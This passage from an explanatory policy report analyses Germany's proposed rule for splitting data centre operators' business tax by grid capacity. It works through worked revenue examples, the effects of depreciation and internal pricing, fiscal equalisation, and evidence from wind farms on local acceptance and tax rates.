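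Using contracted capacity would also give a municipality a reason to want data centre operators to reserve as much power as possible there, even power they did not expect to need for years. This would add to the demand on grid operators, who already have far more requests than they can meet. The effect may be small, because the data centre operator decides how much to reserve and has to consider the cost.

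A data centre that runs on its own gas-fired power station, as EdgeConneX planned in Maintal, might have no connection capacity for tax purposes if it has no grid contract. If the operator had other data centres on the grid, the nine tenths would go to the municipalities that host those. The government also accepts contracts with energy suppliers, so the site might still qualify if a separate company ran the power station.

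The government wants to make contracts that allow a data centre to draw more power as the grid expands more common. The memorandum does not explain whether the tax office should count the current limit or the final one in these contracts, but the reference to the agreed "maximum" suggests the final one.

As a simple compromise, Parliament could keep the grid contract as the basis but count only the power that the site can actually draw and use in the tax year. The two municipal associations, Deutscher Landkreistag and Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund, propose something similar in the special rule they want for truck charging stations. If ten charging points have a rated output of 1 megawatt each but the grid connection can supply only 6 megawatts at once, they would count 6 megawatts. For data centres, they accept the government's yardstick without discussing reserved capacity.

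Bitkom has the better argument on fairness between host municipalities, but the government's version is easier to check. If Parliament wants to avoid rewarding a municipality for a data centre that may never be built, it would have to accept slightly more work for tax offices. Either version would be much better than the wage rule for a municipality whose operator has only one site.

### What towns and counties want

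The two associations support the rule and consider the ratio of 10 to 90 appropriate. They argue that data centres deserve a special rule for the same reasons as wind farms, solar plants and storage. They strongly criticise limiting the rule to firms that only run data centres, because companies have used the same restriction to avoid the wind and solar rule.

They also want parliament to add an evaluation clause in case host municipalities do not benefit as expected. This is sensible, since parliament had to revise its first special rule for wind farms.

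The Deutscher Landkreistag and the Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund see the tax as only one part of a fair settlement. They point out that data centres also need power lines and substations, and ask the federal and state governments to consider further payments modelled on those for wind and solar power. Wind farm operators, for example, can pay nearby municipalities a small amount for each kilowatt-hour they generate. Such a payment does not depend on profit, so a data centre's host municipality could count on it even in years when the operator made a loss.

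The request for a truck charging rule supports legal scholars' warning that each exception leads to demands for another. The associations argue, much as the government does for data centres, that charging stations take up land and bring traffic but operators pay hardly any wages there. They propose the same division, one tenth by wages and nine tenths by power. If parliament agreed, the wage rule would no longer apply to a growing group of businesses with expensive equipment and few employees.

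The associations are much less happy with the rest of the bill. The government expects the income tax changes to cost municipalities 686 million euros in 2027 and between 906 and 944 million in each of the following four years. Municipalities already have a combined annual deficit of almost 30 billion euros. The associations demand that the federal government cover the losses. They say the coalition promised in July to cover all losses except those from the constitutionally required increases in allowances and child benefit.

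The bill would leave a village without a data centre with less money. A village with a large data centre could gain far more in business tax than it loses in income tax. The data centre rule only moves revenue from one municipality to another, so it cannot improve municipal finances as a whole.

### Who gains and who loses

Small municipalities that host large data centres but few of the operator's employees would gain most. Amazon plans data centres in two Brandenburg municipalities, Baruth/Mark and Massen. *Rechenzentrum in Brandenburg*, an August article in the regional newspaper MOZ, described the draft in its headline as a shower of tax money. The amount each town receives would depend on which company runs its data centre and how much profit that company reports in Germany.

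A municipality whose data centre belongs to a separate local company with no other premises would gain nothing, because it already receives all of that company's business tax. The rule would mainly help municipalities that failed to negotiate such an arrangement or whose operator refused one. It would also make future negotiations easier, since a municipality would no longer have to persuade the operator to set up a company just for the tax.

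Cities that host operators' offices but few or none of their data centres would lose the most revenue. The associations do not discuss how these cities should replace it, and the government does not offer them compensation. A large city can probably absorb the loss of one operator's tax, but a small town with a single headquarters could face a serious budget gap.

The large cities' association, the Deutscher Städtetag, did not sign the joint statement. Its members have conflicting interests, because some big cities have both company headquarters and data centres. Frankfurt is the clearest case. InterXion had 15 of its 17 German data centres there in 2020, so the city would probably keep most of that company's tax under the new rule. Frankfurt could even gain from operators that run data centres in the city from offices elsewhere. It would lose revenue from companies that keep their main office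 in the city but build their next large sites in Brandenburg or the Rhineland.

Host municipalities can also lose from such an expansion. Suppose the operator in the example, whose data centre in the village has a 100-megawatt connection, adds one with a 300-megawatt connection in another town. The village's share of the operator's total capacity falls from 100 to 25 percent. If the operator's profit and the village's share of wages stay the same, the village's revenue drops from 12.74 to 3.29 million euros.

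Over time, the new data centre should raise the operator's profit and therefore the amount available for both municipalities, but high depreciation may keep the profit down in the first years. Because the full contracted capacity counts, most of the village's loss could come while the new site is still largely unbuilt. The village's first-year revenue would therefore be a poor basis for long-term spending plans.

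Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much money would change hands across Germany. The federal government says it cannot reliably estimate how many companies would be affected, because the measure is aimed mainly at future data centres. Heise online's *Steuer-Coup gegen Bürgerproteste* (2026) mentions a shift of billions in its headline, but only millions for municipalities in the summary below it.

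For now, the rule would more plausibly move millions of euros a year than billions. At a multiplier of 400 percent, an operator must earn more than 7 billion euros in taxable profit to owe 1 billion in business tax. The three operators in Baker Tilly's comparison earned 47 million euros between them in 2019 and 2020. The industry has grown considerably since then, but it would have to be many times more profitable in Germany for the rule to move billions a year.

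Municipalities that would lose revenue still have a say through their state governments, which vote in the Bundesrat. Berlin and Hamburg are both municipalities and states, so their governments will vote on a rule that affects their own business tax. The effect on other states depends on whether their towns have more of the operators' offices or more of their data centres. Brandenburg has an obvious reason to support the rule, while Hesse has to weigh the interests of its host towns against those of the cities where operators employ their staff.

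## How much money would reach the host municipality?

The village in the example would collect 12.74 million euros under the new rule and, if it were in Bavaria, would keep about 7 million. A larger town that depends on state grants would keep about 4.4 million. Both figures assume that the operator only runs data centres and declares a taxable profit of 100 million euros in Germany. Apportionment only divides tax that a firm owes, so the village would get nothing under any formula if the operator reported no profit.

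### Which firms "exclusively" run data centres

The new rule covers only firms that "exclusively" operate data centres. According to eco's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Bundesministeriums der Finanzen für ein Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026), the rule does not apply to a company with any other business activity. The tax office would continue to divide that company's base amount among municipalities according to wages.

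| Firm | Does the new rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Colocation company that only provides space, power, cooling and security | Yes |
| Cloud company that also sells software or consulting | Probably not |
| Separate company that only runs a cloud group's data centres | Yes, unless it belongs to a tax group with other business |
| Bank with its own data centre | No |
| Data centre subsidiary in a tax group with other business | Probably not |

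Even a colocation company could lose its place in the first row if it had a sideline. Lübcke (2026) warns in *Bündnisgrüne für Rechenzentrumseuro* that supplying waste heat to nearby homes or generating solar power might be enough, and that even a small staff kiosk raises doubts. Lübcke, a Green member of the Bundestag from Brandenburg, has a political interest in finding faults in the bill, but its wording does leave this open. The waste heat example is the most awkward for the government because it wants new data centres to supply heat, and an operator that did so could cost its host municipality most of the extra tax.

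Whether a cloud company qualifies depends on what it sells. Renting out computing power is close to operating a data centre, because the planned legal definition includes data processing. Software licensing, consulting and online retail are separate businesses. Some groups already put their data centres in a separate company, as Microsoft did in Germany. Such a company could qualify even though the rest of the group does not.

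Excluding the bank makes sense because its profit comes from loans and fees. If it were included, nine tenths of the tax on that profit would go to the town with the servers under the new formula. The bank could move its data centre into a subsidiary, but many IT subsidiaries also develop software, so they would fail the test.

The largest gap concerns tax groups, for which the tax office divides a single base amount. Neither the clause nor the explanatory memorandum mentions them. On the most natural reading, the clause would apply only if the whole group did nothing but run data centres.

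In the earlier example of a subsidiary that earns 40 of the 100 million euros, the village would get 5.6 million only if the subsidiary stayed outside the tax group. If the subsidiary belonged to a tax group that also sells software, the village would get 1.4 million. The host municipality has no say in whether the subsidiary joins. Companies form tax groups mainly to offset one company's losses against another's profits, and they must commit to the profit transfer for at least five years.

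Like the municipal associations, Lübcke criticises the restriction, arguing that a municipality's share should not depend on how a company organises its subsidiaries.

Parliament could solve the kiosk and waste heat problems quite easily, because it has already relaxed a similar condition elsewhere in the Business Tax Act. A company that exclusively manages its own property can exempt the income from business tax. Since 2021 it has kept this exemption even if it also provides other services to its tenants, as long as the income from them is no more than 5 percent of its rent. A higher limit applies to electricity from renewable sources. A comparable allowance for data centres would let an operator sell heat without reducing the host municipality's tax revenue.

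Tax groups would need a separate solution. The tax office already works out each subsidiary's business income before adding the amounts together, so parliament could apply the new formula only to the data centre subsidiary's income. The tax office would have more work, but it would not have to estimate how much profit a data centre earned inside a mixed company.

### The definition of a data centre

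The tax clause uses the definition of a data centre in the planned section 2, number 18 of the Energy Efficiency Act. Besides meeting the 500-kilowatt threshold, a data centre must be a structure or group of structures used to house, connect and run computer systems for storing, processing or distributing data. The definition also includes associated activities.

When eco commented on 24 August 2026, this definition was only in a cabinet draft and had no legal effect. The association asked the finance ministry to make this clear, and the federal government did so in the memorandum to the bill. The energy bill would also give data centres more time to meet efficiency requirements and switch to renewable power, which the opposition calls a step backwards, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026). If parliament changed the threshold or the numbering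 in the energy bill, it would have to check the tax clause too.

The threshold and the word "exclusively" could together have an unintended effect. An operator might run two large data centres and, in a third town, a 400-kilowatt site that is too small to count as a data centre under the act. On a strict reading, the operator would not qualify for the new rule, and the municipalities hosting the two large sites would lose their nine tenths. A tax office might well treat the small site as an associated activity, but the bill does not specify this.

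A new building may also fall below the threshold at first, because the definition counts installed equipment, and customers install most of the equipment in a colocation centre. A company whose only building has power and cooling but hardly any servers may not yet count as a data centre operator under the definition. The effect on tax revenue is probably small, because such a company is unlikely to make a profit.

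### Depreciation delays the tax

The accelerated write-off for movable equipment is three times the normal annual rate, capped at 30 percent of the remaining value. The option comes from an investment law that the Bundesrat approved unanimously on 11 July 2025, according to WTS's *Tax Weekly* (2025).

The benefit to an operator depends on the useful life the tax office assumes for the equipment. The annual rate rises from 10 to 30 percent for a useful life of ten years, and from 5 to 15 percent for twenty years. Operators gain nothing on servers with a useful life of three years, because the normal method already allows 33 percent a year. The building does not qualify because it is not movable, but technical installations such as server cooling and generators generally count as movable even if they are fixed to it.

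Suppose the operator in the example buys equipment for 400 million euros in January 2027, with a useful life of ten years. Before writing it off, it earns 140 million a year. With equal instalments of 40 million, its taxable profit is the familiar 100 million, and the village collects 12.74 million every year. With the accelerated method, the figures look like this:

| Year | Write-off | Taxable profit | Village's revenue |
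|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €120.0 million | €20.0 million | €2.55 million |
| 2 | €84.0 million | €56.0 million | €7.13 million |
| 3 | €58.8 million | €81.2 million | €10.34 million |
| 5 | €28.8 million | €111.2 million | €14.17 million |
| 10 | €11.0 million | €129.0 million | €16.44 million |

The village collects 127.4 million euros over the ten years with either depreciation method. Accelerated depreciation therefore delays the village's tax revenue and loses it interest, but does not reduce the total tax, as long as the operator stays profitable and does not move its profits elsewhere. The delay would come in the years when a council has to show residents what the data centre has brought them.

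If the write-offs exceed the profit, the operator makes a tax loss and can deduct it from later profits. Business tax law limits the deduction each year to the first million euros of profit plus 60 percent of the rest. An operator with large losses from earlier years and a new profit of 100 million euros would still pay tax on 39.6 million, of which the host municipality would receive about 5 million.

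### Interest, internal prices and property companies

A group can finance its data centre company with a loan instead of equity. The interest reduces the company's profit in Germany and becomes income for the lender, which may be a sister company abroad.

German law limits how much a company can reduce its taxable profit by deducting interest. Once its net interest reaches 3 million euros, the company can generally deduct that interest only up to 30 percent of its profit before interest, tax and depreciation. For the business tax, it must then add back a quarter of its financing costs above 200,000 euros. Since 2024, a company that borrows from a foreign member of its group has also had to show that it can service the loan and needs the money for its business.

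If the operator in the example borrows 500 million euros at 5 percent, it pays 25 million in interest, which is below the 30 percent limit. It adds back 6.2 million of that interest, so its taxable profit falls by 18.8 million and the village's revenue falls by 2.4 million, or just under a fifth.

Internal prices can reduce the profit much more. If a foreign sister company sells the cloud services, the German company's profit depends on the fee the sister company pays it to run the data centre. German law requires the fee that independent companies would have agreed, and the tax office can correct a fee that is too low. But a fee that covers costs plus a modest margin is common and often lawful for a company that provides a routine service and takes little risk.

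At costs of 200 million euros a year and a margin of 5 percent, the German company makes a profit of 10 million. The village would collect 1.27 million instead of 12.74 million. The data centre's land use, electricity demand and noise are the same in both cases.

Accelerated depreciation makes this even worse for the village. Suppose the company writes off the 400 million euros of equipment in equal instalments in its commercial accounts, which determine the fee, but uses the accelerated method for tax. It would then report tax losses of 70 million euros in the first year, 34 million in the second and about 9 million in the third. The village would receive nothing for three years and only about 400,000 euros in the fourth. The money would arrive later, but the total over ten years would still be 12.74 million euros, the amount the village was supposed to get in one year.

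In its report for North Rhine-Westphalia, Baker Tilly advises municipalities to check how internal prices affect an operator's profit forecast and to adjust the forecast upwards if necessary. The adjusted forecast is useful in negotiations, but it does not change the tax, because the municipality has to accept the tax office's base amount.

A separate property company can also reduce the host's revenue. According to Baker Tilly, some operators own the land, infrastructure and servers, while others rent some or all of them. If an operator rents its building for 30 million euros a year, it deducts the rent from its profit and adds back about 3.7 million euros when calculating business tax. This reduces the village's revenue by about 3.4 million euros. The loss is smaller if the operator's own depreciation and financing costs fall because it doesn't own the building.

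The property company pays no business tax on the rent if it qualifies for the exemption for firms that only manage their own property. Qualifying is difficult with a data centre, because letting the cooling and emergency power systems along with the building can disqualify the company. It would normally have to leave the operator to provide those systems. The exemption is also unavailable if the property serves the business of one of the company's shareholders, as it would if the operator owned the company.

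If the property company does not qualify, it pays business tax, but probably not to the village. A landlord does not normally have business premises in a building it lets to somebody else, so the tax goes to the place where the company is managed. The new rule would not change this, because the property company does not operate a data centre.

Internal prices probably matter most of these four, and the accounts of Microsoft and Equinix show that large operators used them. The other three are legally possible, but the law does not show how often they occur. Tax secrecy prevents towns from publishing what a single operator pays, and the government did not estimate operators' profits in its bill.

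### What the village has to pass on

A municipality first pays part of the business tax it collects to the federal government and the state. This levy equals 35 percent of the base amount, not of the revenue, with 14.5 percentage points going to the federal government and 20.5 to the state. The village's part of the base amount is 3.185 million euros, so it pays 1.11 million and keeps 11.63 million.

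The proportion is similar for a different measure in the tax bill. The federal government expects a higher flat-rate tax on low-paid part-time jobs to reduce business tax revenue by 75 million euros a year. Municipalities would bear 69 million of this, the federal government 3 million and the states together 3 million.

The other deductions vary from state to state. Bavaria is a suitable example because an investor wants to build Germany's largest data centre there, at Wenzenbach. Under the Bavarian Fiscal Equalisation Act, the state compares what a municipality is deemed to need with its tax strength, a standardised measure of its revenue. If the tax strength is lower, the state pays the municipality a grant of 55 percent of the gap.

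Bavaria calculates tax strength by applying a uniform multiplier of 310 percent to the base amount, adding a tenth of the revenue above that level and subtracting the levy. For the village this comes to about 9.05 million euros. The county also uses tax strength, plus 80 percent of the previous year's state grant, to calculate its own county levy, which its municipalities pay towards its budget. Each county sets its own rate, and 45 percent is a realistic assumption.

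How much the municipality would keep depends on the size of its previous grant. A village of a few thousand people might lose its entire grant of 1 million euros. A larger town with a grant of 5 million or more would lose 55 cents for each additional euro of tax strength, though its county levy would rise by less.

| | Village with a grant of €1 million | Town with a grant of €5 million or more |
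|---|---|---|
| Business tax collected | €12.74 million | €12.74 million |
| Levy to federal government and state | –€1.11 million | –€1.11 million |
| Lost state grant | –€1.00 million | –€4.98 million |
| Additional county levy | –€3.71 million | –€2.28 million |
| Remaining | €6.92 million | €4.37 million |

The village keeps 54 percent and the town 34 percent. The town could keep less in North Rhine-Westphalia, where the state makes up 90 percent of the gap and therefore cuts its grants by more when a municipality's revenue rises. The rest still benefits the public, because the county spends its levy on schools, roads and social services, and the state can give the grants it saves to other municipalities. But a mayor who promises residents the full 12.74 million euros would be overstating what the municipality keeps.

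The deductions also come late because Bavaria bases them on tax revenue from two years earlier. The village could therefore keep the full 11.63 million at first, but it would later have to pay the county levy on that revenue even if the operator's profit had since collapsed. A careful council would set aside about 4.7 million of each year's revenue for the deductions.

The same system offsets part of the loss for the city with the headquarters. When its business tax falls by 13.04 million euros, it pays the federal government and the state about 1 million euros less in levy, and it may later receive a larger grant.

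Equalisation also makes it less attractive to undercut other municipalities. If the village lowered its multiplier from 400 to 280 percent to attract the operator, it would collect 8.92 million euros. Bavaria would still calculate the village's tax strength using a multiplier of 310 percent, so the village would keep about 3.2 million euros after all deductions, less than half of what it would keep at 400 percent. If it raised the multiplier to 440 percent, it would keep more than nine tenths of the additional revenue.

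### Guarantee payments

Baker Tilly recommends a guarantee payment, a fixed yearly amount that the operator pays in addition to its business tax. It protects the town if profits are low, but the town does not benefit if they rise sharply.

The consultancy suggests calculating the payment in several ways and comparing the results. One method uses the share of depreciation in the operator's costs, and another uses the operator's sales to outside customers. The simplest estimates how much tax the town would have received if it had given the land to small and medium-sized firms instead. Baker Tilly puts this at €176,000 to €1 million a year for each firm.

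If ten such firms would fit on the site, they would pay 2.54 million euros in business tax at the average of 254,000 each. The town then subtracts the business tax it expects from the data centre. Under the wage rule that is 1.4 million, so the guarantee payment would be 1.14 million a year. Under the new rule, the village in the example would expect far more tax from the data centre than from the ten firms, so it would have no reason to ask for a payment on this basis. If the operator's German profit were only 10 million, however, there would still be a gap of 1.27 million.

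The contract needs to last as long as the data centre operates, with an agreed minimum term and a clear starting date. Baker Tilly also recommends a guarantee from the parent group, since the local company may have little money. It further recommends that the contract give the town an option to buy back the land and require the company to demolish the buildings. Several municipalities could negotiate together so that the operator cannot play them off against one another.

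The legal difficulties are considerable. The payment must not replace the business tax or resemble a tax, because a municipality cannot create its own tax by contract. Baker Tilly's model therefore ties the agreement to the sale of land. This gives the town a private contract as the basis for the payment, but it is of little use if the operator buys the land from somebody else. A town also may not sell its planning decisions. Anything it demands in a planning contract must be reasonable and connected with the project, such as the cost of a new road. Baker Tilly calls for a further detailed legal review before anyone signs.

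The Renewable Energy Sources Act protects wind farm operators and nearby municipalities from accusations of bribery when operators pay the municipalities up to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. There is no such provision for data centres, but Parliament could create one without changing the business tax.

Baker Tilly also considered splitting the business tax by contract, with nine tenths going to the host municipality and one tenth to the headquarters municipality, but rejected this as a short-term solution for constitutional reasons. The 2027 tax bill would set the same split by law, which would remove that objection for the firms it covers.

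### The two Green proposals

The Greens have proposed two ways of giving host municipalities more money. One, by Dröge (2026) in *Souverän gegen Big Tech*, would make the business tax of large businesses with few employees reflect electricity consumption as well as wages. This would cover more than data centres, and might include highly automated warehouses or hydrogen plants.

Dröge does not require a firm to run data centres exclusively, so the proposal could include an operator that also sells heat. It is less clear whether the proposal would cover a cloud company with thousands of office workers, which is a large business but not one with few employees. If the test applied to each site rather than to the whole firm, the data centre would qualify, but its electricity consumption could then bring the municipality tax on profits from quite different activities. The paper gives neither a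 threshold nor a ratio. It remains a strategy paper, and the Greens' motion at the finance committee's hearing on 4 November concerned child benefit, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Anhörung zum Einkommensteuerreformgesetz 2027* (2026).

The party's Brandenburg branch has a more detailed proposal for a state law that would oblige operators to pay the host municipality 10,000 euros a year for each megawatt of connection capacity. The obligation would start at 300 kilowatts and cover new data centres and extensions. Operators would pay only for capacity they had built, made ready for use and connected to the grid, not for capacity they had only reserved. The municipality would keep the whole amount, because the state would not count it in fiscal equalisation.

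The payment would apply only where the new apportionment rule does not. It is meant for municipalities that host a mixed company or a subsidiary in a tax group. Without it, these municipalities would receive only their share under the wage rule.

A 100-megawatt site would bring 1 million euros a year. If the site ran at full power all year, the payment would cost the operator about 0.11 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 1 percent of its electricity bill at a price of 10 cents. That is unlikely to decide whether a company builds in Brandenburg, but unlike apportionment, the payment is an additional charge.

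The rule could be vulnerable in court because a company that runs only data centres would pay nothing extra, while a competitor that also sells software would owe a million euros for an identical building. The state would have to justify the difference. In 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld a law in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern that made wind farm developers share their returns with residents and municipalities. But the court relied heavily on climate protection, which the Basic Law requires and which has more constitutional weight than digital sovereignty.

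The table compares the payment with the business tax from a 100-megawatt site. It again assumes that the village has a multiplier of 400 percent and a tenth of the operator's wages. The fourth column uses the Bavarian deductions for a village with a grant of 1 million euros; Brandenburg's percentages differ.

| Operator's taxable profit | Tax under the wage rule | Tax under the new rule | What the village keeps of the tax under the new rule | Payment per megawatt |
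|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €0.07 million | €0.64 million | €0.22 million | €1 million |
| €10 million | €0.14 million | €1.27 million | €0.44 million | €1 million |
| €25 million | €0.35 million | €3.19 million | €1.25 million | €1 million |
| €100 million | €1.40 million | €12.74 million | €6.92 million | €1 million |

A village still subject to the wage rule would gain a lot from the payment at any of these profits. After deductions, the payment is worth more than the village would receive under the new rule as long as the operator's profit is below about 22 million euros. Before deductions, that threshold is just under 8 million.

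The Brandenburg proposal therefore misses municipalities where a company runs only data centres but reports a small profit because a foreign sister company collects the revenue. The new rule applies to such a company instead of the payment. At a profit of 5 million euros, the host village would keep 220,000 euros, while a neighbouring village with a mixed company would receive 1 million euros. The state could avoid this by making the payment a minimum, so that every operator owes 10,000 euros per megawatt, less the business tax it already pays to the host.

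## Would more tax revenue change local decisions?

More tax revenue could change the outcome of a close vote in a town council, but it would probably reduce residents' opposition only partly. The nearest comparison is with wind farms. When a tax reform gave municipalities with wind farms more money, the loss of political support caused by a new turbine shrank by about a third. The data centre rule is still a bill, so its effect has not been tested in this way.

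### The government's argument

In its strategy, the German government calls municipal support one of the decisive factors for any new industrial project. It wants economic incentives to make data centres attractive to the municipality, its residents and local businesses. It expects the new rule for apportioning business tax to raise acceptance, but cites no study in support of the measure.

The argument consists of four claims:

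1. Councils turn data centres down partly because their municipality gains little from them.
2. The new rule makes that gain much larger.
3. A larger gain persuades councils to zone land.
4. Residents accept a data centre once their municipality benefits from it.

A municipality's gain depends on the profit that the operator reports in Germany. A Bavarian village with 3,000 residents would keep about 2,300 euros per resident each year if the operator's taxable profit were 100 million euros, but less than 150 euros if it were 10 million. The council has to vote on the development plan years before it knows the profit, so a cautious council will value the promised revenue at much less than the higher figure.

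### Money in council decisions

Groß-Gerau fits the government's argument best. Three councillors could have reversed the refusal there by changing their votes, and the new rule would have weakened the complaint that the tax would not stay in the town. But opponents also objected to the buildings themselves, so it is unclear whether more tax revenue would have changed three votes.

Other towns have accepted data centres under the wage rule. In the Spreewald, a region south-east of Berlin, Lübbenau is building one and Luckau is planning one, while nearby Lübben has no such initiative, according to Lausitzer Rundschau's *Rechenzentrum in Lübben*. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, is developing the Lübbenau site. A photograph in MOZ shows the site under construction on 18 August 2026, the day the finance ministry published its draft of the tax bill, so the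 new rule is very unlikely to have persuaded Lübbenau to zone the land.

Libbe observes that German cities and regions have long competed to offer data centres land and faster permits. Low tax revenue evidently does not deter every council. Low revenue probably matters most where other firms want the same land.

Within a week of the draft, MOZ was covering the reactions of Brandenburg's municipalities and the position of the state's digital minister, Benjamin Grimm. The state's Greens wanted more than the federal government was offering. Their chair, Clemens Rostock, argued in November that municipalities need reliable revenue because they have to adapt their infrastructure to data centres, as Lübcke reports. He asked the state government and the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats in the state parliament to adopt the proposed payment per megawatt, under another name if they preferred.

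Rostock's point about reliability matters to the council's decision. Councillors can quote the amount of a per-megawatt payment before the vote, but they can only forecast business tax revenue, which depends on a company's profit. Fewer councillors may therefore be persuaded by an uncertain 7 million euros than by a guaranteed 1 million.

### A survey of residents

Two thirds of people in Germany would welcome a new data centre where they live, according to Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026). Bitkom's research arm interviewed 1,006 people aged 16 and over by telephone between early July and early August 2026. The main results were:

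| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive about a new data centre in their own town | 66% |
| Of whom very positive | 40% of all respondents |
| Somewhat or very negative about it | 25% |
| Data centres use too much energy | 88% |
| Germany needs more data centres | 73% |
| Somebody should explain better what new data centres are for | 92% |

With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the majority is clear. At least 54 percent of respondents must have welcomed a local data centre even though they thought data centres use too much energy.

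The survey question's wording makes the result less useful for predicting a local dispute. Interviewers asked people to imagine a new data centre in their town and give their view of it "quite fundamentally", without mentioning its size, its diesel generators or its distance from their home. People who picture an office-sized building may answer differently from people who have seen plans for five large halls. Bitkom itself notes that general approval does not prevent resistance to particular projects.

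Bitkom also has an interest in the answer, because it represents companies that build and use data centres. It published the survey on the day the cabinet approved the tax bill, and its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, supported the larger tax share as financial compensation. The questions it published do not mention tax revenue, so the survey cannot show whether the money would turn any of the 25 percent into supporters.

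Opposition from a quarter of residents can be enough to stop a project. In a town with 10,000 adults, that is 2,500 people, far more than a citizens' initiative needs to fill a council meeting, and residents who are mildly in favour have less reason to attend.

### Evidence from wind farms

Wind power shows the same gap between general approval and local resistance. In *Support for Renewable Energy*, Germeshausen, Heim and Wagner (2021, revised 2025) measured support using people's behaviour rather than survey answers. They looked at how many people searched only for green electricity, using 35 million searches on electricity price comparison websites, and at the Green Party's vote share in four federal elections from 2005 to 2017.

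The three economists used differences in federal subsidies, which varied with local wind conditions and changed over time. These differences made turbines more profitable in some places than in others for reasons unrelated to changes in local opinion. Simply comparing places with and without turbines would be misleading, because residents who dislike wind farms may keep them out.

They estimate that each additional turbine reduced searches for green electricity in its postcode area by 24 percent and the Green vote in its municipality by 10 percent, or about 0.9 percentage points from an average share of 8.6 percent. The Green vote fell by 14 percent per turbine in places without earlier turbines and by 7 percent where turbines already stood, which suggests that residents partly get used to them.

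The loss of Green votes was a third smaller once host municipalities began to benefit from a reform of the business tax. Given the years studied, that reform must be the 2009 special rule for wind farms. Germeshausen and colleagues call this first evidence that compensation could work, although about two thirds of the loss remained.

The effect could be larger or smaller for data centres. A profitable data centre could bring in far more tax under the new rule than a few turbines did. But many people who dislike the look of a turbine still value its clean electricity, while a data centre consumes electricity, and most respondents in Bitkom's survey thought data centres used too much. The Green vote is also an indirect measure, since a resident can stop voting for the party without joining a campaign against the next wind farm.

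Money for the municipality is also different from money for its residents. Heim, Liebensteiner and Michelet (2026), in *Spin city*, used a similar method for German municipalities from 2008 to 2017. They estimate these effects of each additional turbine:

| Outcome in the municipality | Change per turbine |
|---|---|
| Tax capacity | +1.8% |
| House prices | –1.9% |
| Apartment rents | –2.1% |
| Overnight stays in hotels | –1.5% |
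| Permits for new homes | –2.2% |

The owner of a house worth 400,000 euros would lose 7,600 euros at the average effect. In municipalities that had no turbines in 2007, house prices fell by about 5.5 percent per turbine, though this estimate comes from a much smaller sample and is less certain. Because the town gains tax revenue while homeowners lose money, a council and its residents can reasonably disagree about the same project. Heim and colleagues recommend spending the extra tax on local services and amenities, but they did not test whether this makes up for the losses.

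Case studies give a similar picture. The Agency for Renewable Energies examined ten German wind projects and found that many residents remained critical of nearby turbines despite payments to their municipality, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The wind farm saves our swimming pool*. The finding is more credible because the agency promotes wind and solar power, so it had more reason to report that payments solve the problem. But Silvia Scheu-Menzer, the mayor of Hünfelden in Hesse, said the money had helped there. She argued to residents that the wind farm would save their swimming pool.

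### Would councils zone more land?

The studies of votes and house prices do not measure whether councils zone more land when they receive more tax. This gap is the weakest part of the government's argument, because residents' acceptance helps meet the capacity target only if it leads to development plans.

*Harnessing the Wind* (Serra-Sala) compared Spanish municipal budgets from 1994 to 2022 and found that wind farms raised host municipalities' revenue per resident by 45 percent on average. The wider economy may benefit much less. May and Nilsen (2019) found no statistically significant effect of wind power on economic output per person in German counties. They conclude that local economic benefits alone cannot explain the growth of wind power, and mention an interest in clean energy as another possible motive. However, counties are large, so the figures could miss a gain in one village.

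Wind farms are also an imperfect guide to how councils would zone land for data centres. Developers can usually build turbines without a development plan, but a data centre usually needs the council to approve one. Money for the municipality could have more influence on decisions about data centres than it had on wind farms, because the municipality would both receive the tax and make the decision.

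Researchers could use the 2009 wind rule to test whether more tax revenue changes local decisions. The rule brought a large gain to municipalities whose wind farm operators had their offices elsewhere, but nothing to those that already received all the tax. If money persuades councils, the number of wind projects they supported should have risen more after 2009 in the first group than in the second. A similar comparison would be possible for data centres a few years after the new rule takes effect. It would have to exclude towns without free grid capacity, because a data centre cannot operate there even if the council supports it.

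### What host towns do with their tax rate

A council that has attracted a large data centre will be tempted to raise its multiplier. Langenmayr and Simmler (2017), in *Why the Current Tax Rate Tells You Little*, explain why with a simple model. A municipality must charge all firms the same rate. If it raises the rate, it collects more from the firms that stay, but some of those that can move will leave. A wind turbine cannot leave, so its arrival makes a higher rate more attractive:

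*Best rate with an immobile firm = best rate without it + ½ × (profit of the immobile firm ÷ profits of all mobile firms)*

The model rests on strong assumptions about the cost of moving, so the formula can indicate the direction of the change but not its size. To measure the size, the two economists studied German municipalities from 1999 to 2011, when subsidies rapidly increased the number of wind turbines. The location of turbines depends mainly on wind strength, which a council's tax policy cannot affect.

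Their later estimates are larger. In the 2017 paper, the tax rate rose by about 6 percent, or one percentage point, when immobile firms went from none of the tax base to half of it. The published version, *Firm mobility and jurisdictions’ tax rate choices*, gives a rise of up to 24 percent. *Expectations about future tax rates and firm entry* (Langenmayr and Simmler, 2024) gives a rise of around 20 percent, or three percentage points, when immobile firms go from none of a municipality's tax base to all of it. A small village with one profitable data centre would be close to that extreme.

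Ellhöft, a village of 113 people on the Danish border, had left its business tax rate unchanged for nine years. After four wind turbines went up in 2007, it raised the rate by 25 percent. The turbines bring it several hundred thousand euros a year.

If the village in the earlier example raised its multiplier by 20 percent, from 400 to 480, it would collect 15.3 million euros from the operator under the new rule, 2.5 million more than without the increase. The operator's total bill would be about 850,000 euros higher than it is today. A local company with a taxable profit of 100,000 euros would pay 16,800 euros instead of 14,000, although the data centre may have brought it no business.

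Other firms seem to expect tax increases. Langenmayr and Simmler studied new firms in German municipalities from 1998 to 2006 and found that around 10 percent fewer started up where the likely increase in the tax rate was largest. A host town could therefore gain a data centre but lose some of the small firms that employ its residents. The council cannot easily prevent this by promising not to raise the rate, because it sets the multiplier every year and a later council may need the money.

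A village may advertise a low multiplier to attract an operator, then raise it once the building is finished. An operator that expects this will give less weight to the advertised rate and more to its grid connection, so villages have less reason to undercut each other.

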